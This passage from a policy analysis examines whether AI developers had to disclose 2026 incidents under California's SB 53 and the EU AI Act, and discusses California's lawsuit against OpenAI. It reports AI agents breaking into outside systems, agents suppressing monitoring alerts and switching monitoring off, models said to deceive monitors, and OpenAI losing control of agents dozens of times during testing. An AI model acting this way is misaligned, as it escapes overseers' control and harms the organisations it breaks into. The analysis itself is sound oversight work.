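The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, is a closer fit. In its lawsuit, the state describes OpenAI models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Of everything the developers disclosed in 2026, this looks like the best candidate for a reportable incident under SB 53. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether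 it qualifies, which would depend on whether the agents had deceived anyone, rather than just being able to, and on how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their 72-hour deadlines probably wouldn't apply if the Medicare incident happened again in 2027. If OpenAI had been required to report that incident, a penalty of $1 million for each day after a 72-hour limit would have totaled about $23 million. Without that requirement, OpenAI would have owed nothing, however large the daily penalty.

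Other American laws leave much the same gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) concludes that they mostly do not, unless the behaviour has already caused concrete harm. A break-in during a test would rarely matter enough to the shareholders of a company as large as Google's parent to start the SEC's four-day deadline. State breach laws apply when certain personal data is exposed, and most of the known AI break-ins did not expose such data. Legislators also wrote those laws for the hacked organisation, assuming that the hacker would not give notice. In the Medicare case, the company behind the intruder knew about the break-in first and had a legal incentive to say nothing.

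Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing the narrower law instead.

OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a post on 21 August 2026, it asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that OpenAI may have a competitive motive. It has already paid for much of this security work, and Darren Kimura, a technology executive, pointed out that smaller competitors may not be able to absorb the cost.

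Whatever the motive, the proposed duty to monitor would directly address detection lag, which accounted for most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases. The timing is awkward, though, because OpenAI had found the Medicare break-in in mid-August. It probably knew of the break-in when it asked for a law about models that break into computer systems, 20 days before it told Australia.

### The EU asks for more

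OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had to. Under European Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. On a narrow reading of the AI Act, the attack wasn't serious enough to require a report. OpenAI may have reported it to avoid a dispute over whether it was required to.

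A second dispute, which could matter more, is whether the Act's exemption for research covers testing. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that they are outside the Commission's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The other side can cite Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that has not been put on the market. If the exemption covers testing, the EU's reporting duty would not cover most of the year's incidents.

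Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, although press reports at the time called this an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission wants to know more about the break-ins and whether they affected any organisations in the EU.

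People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That is a different violation from reporting late, so even a large fine might provide little evidence about deadlines. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first disclosure both came before 2 August, when the Commission gained its power to fine model providers. The Commission would have a stronger case for a fine if the conduct continued after that date, or if a provider gave a misleading answer to one of its October requests.

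A daily penalty would be practical here because the Commission knows which incidents it is asking about and when the answers are due. But it appears to have no such penalty for incidents that involve no product, so a company that delayed its replies wouldn't face a fine that grew each day.

### Evaluations: one accusation and one volunteer

Disputes over safety evaluations have been rarer than disputes over incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by launching a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its published framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had in effect classed the model as capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards in some such cases.

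This allegation concerned missing safeguards rather than a late document, so no deadline would have settled it. But a small group without special access could compare OpenAI's framework with its classification of the model because the company had published both. Nobody outside the company could have made this comparison for the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, because developers are required to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model.

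OpenAI volunteered one important result before a launch. In August 2026 it announced that a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. It said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. Without the announcement, California might have learned of the result up to three months later, in a confidential summary under SB 53, and the public when the model came out. But the announcement came a month after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had strong reason to appear candid. A company without a recent scandal would be under less pressure to publish such a result.

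### What California is suing over

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties.

California doesn't appear to allege in the suit that OpenAI failed to report an incident on time. The state cites its unfair competition and public nuisance laws in the caption, and in the introduction it accuses OpenAI of careless testing, misleading promises about safety and obstructing the state's inquiries. The unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the state could use it to allege a violation of SB 53. A claim about late reporting would be hard to reconcile with the state's earlier view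 that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable. The state could more easily claim that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, since it alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

In the complaint, the California Attorney General says that since the attack, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages with brief descriptions of selected incidents.

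OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including detailed technical and independent reports, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. He also said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The suit's claims are still allegations in a case that has barely begun, and a court may find that some of the subpoenas were too broad.

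If the state is right about the subpoenas, though, a daily penalty would suit this dispute better than any other from 2026. Bonta's office knows that more than 80 incidents exist and that OpenAI has records of them. A judge could order the company to produce a list by a set date, with the basic facts of each incident, and fine it for each day the list is late. The order would have to specify the contents, as the European Commission's order to Microsoft did, or OpenAI could end the penalty by submitting another set of brief descriptions.

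### The incidents nobody has seen

The tables include only the seven cases that became public, which are probably a poor sample. OpenAI accounts for two of them, or a few more if each Australian government site is counted separately, but it reported more than 80 incidents to California. Many of the unlisted incidents may never have reached an outside system, so they aren't necessarily hidden break-ins. Even so, the gap is large enough to make any average from the tables unreliable.

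The way the cases surfaced also affects which ones are missing. Hugging Face noticed an attack on itself, a newspaper asked Google a question, and OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old logs. An incident would be missing from this list if the victim didn't notice it, nobody leaked it and the developer didn't search for it. The models predict that a company would keep quiet under those same conditions. If Pusateri is right that every major lab has found this problem, it is odd that only three developers are on the list.

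The table probably understates detection lags, because incidents with long lags are especially likely to be missing. If a developer still hadn't discovered a 1 July incident by 5 December, its detection lag would be more than 157 days, and nobody could include it yet. Anthropic's January break-in is on the list only because the company went back over an incomplete search.

Comparisons between the developers have the same weakness as comparisons between Tesla and other carmakers. Anthropic has the longest detection lag of the three partly because it searched its old records.
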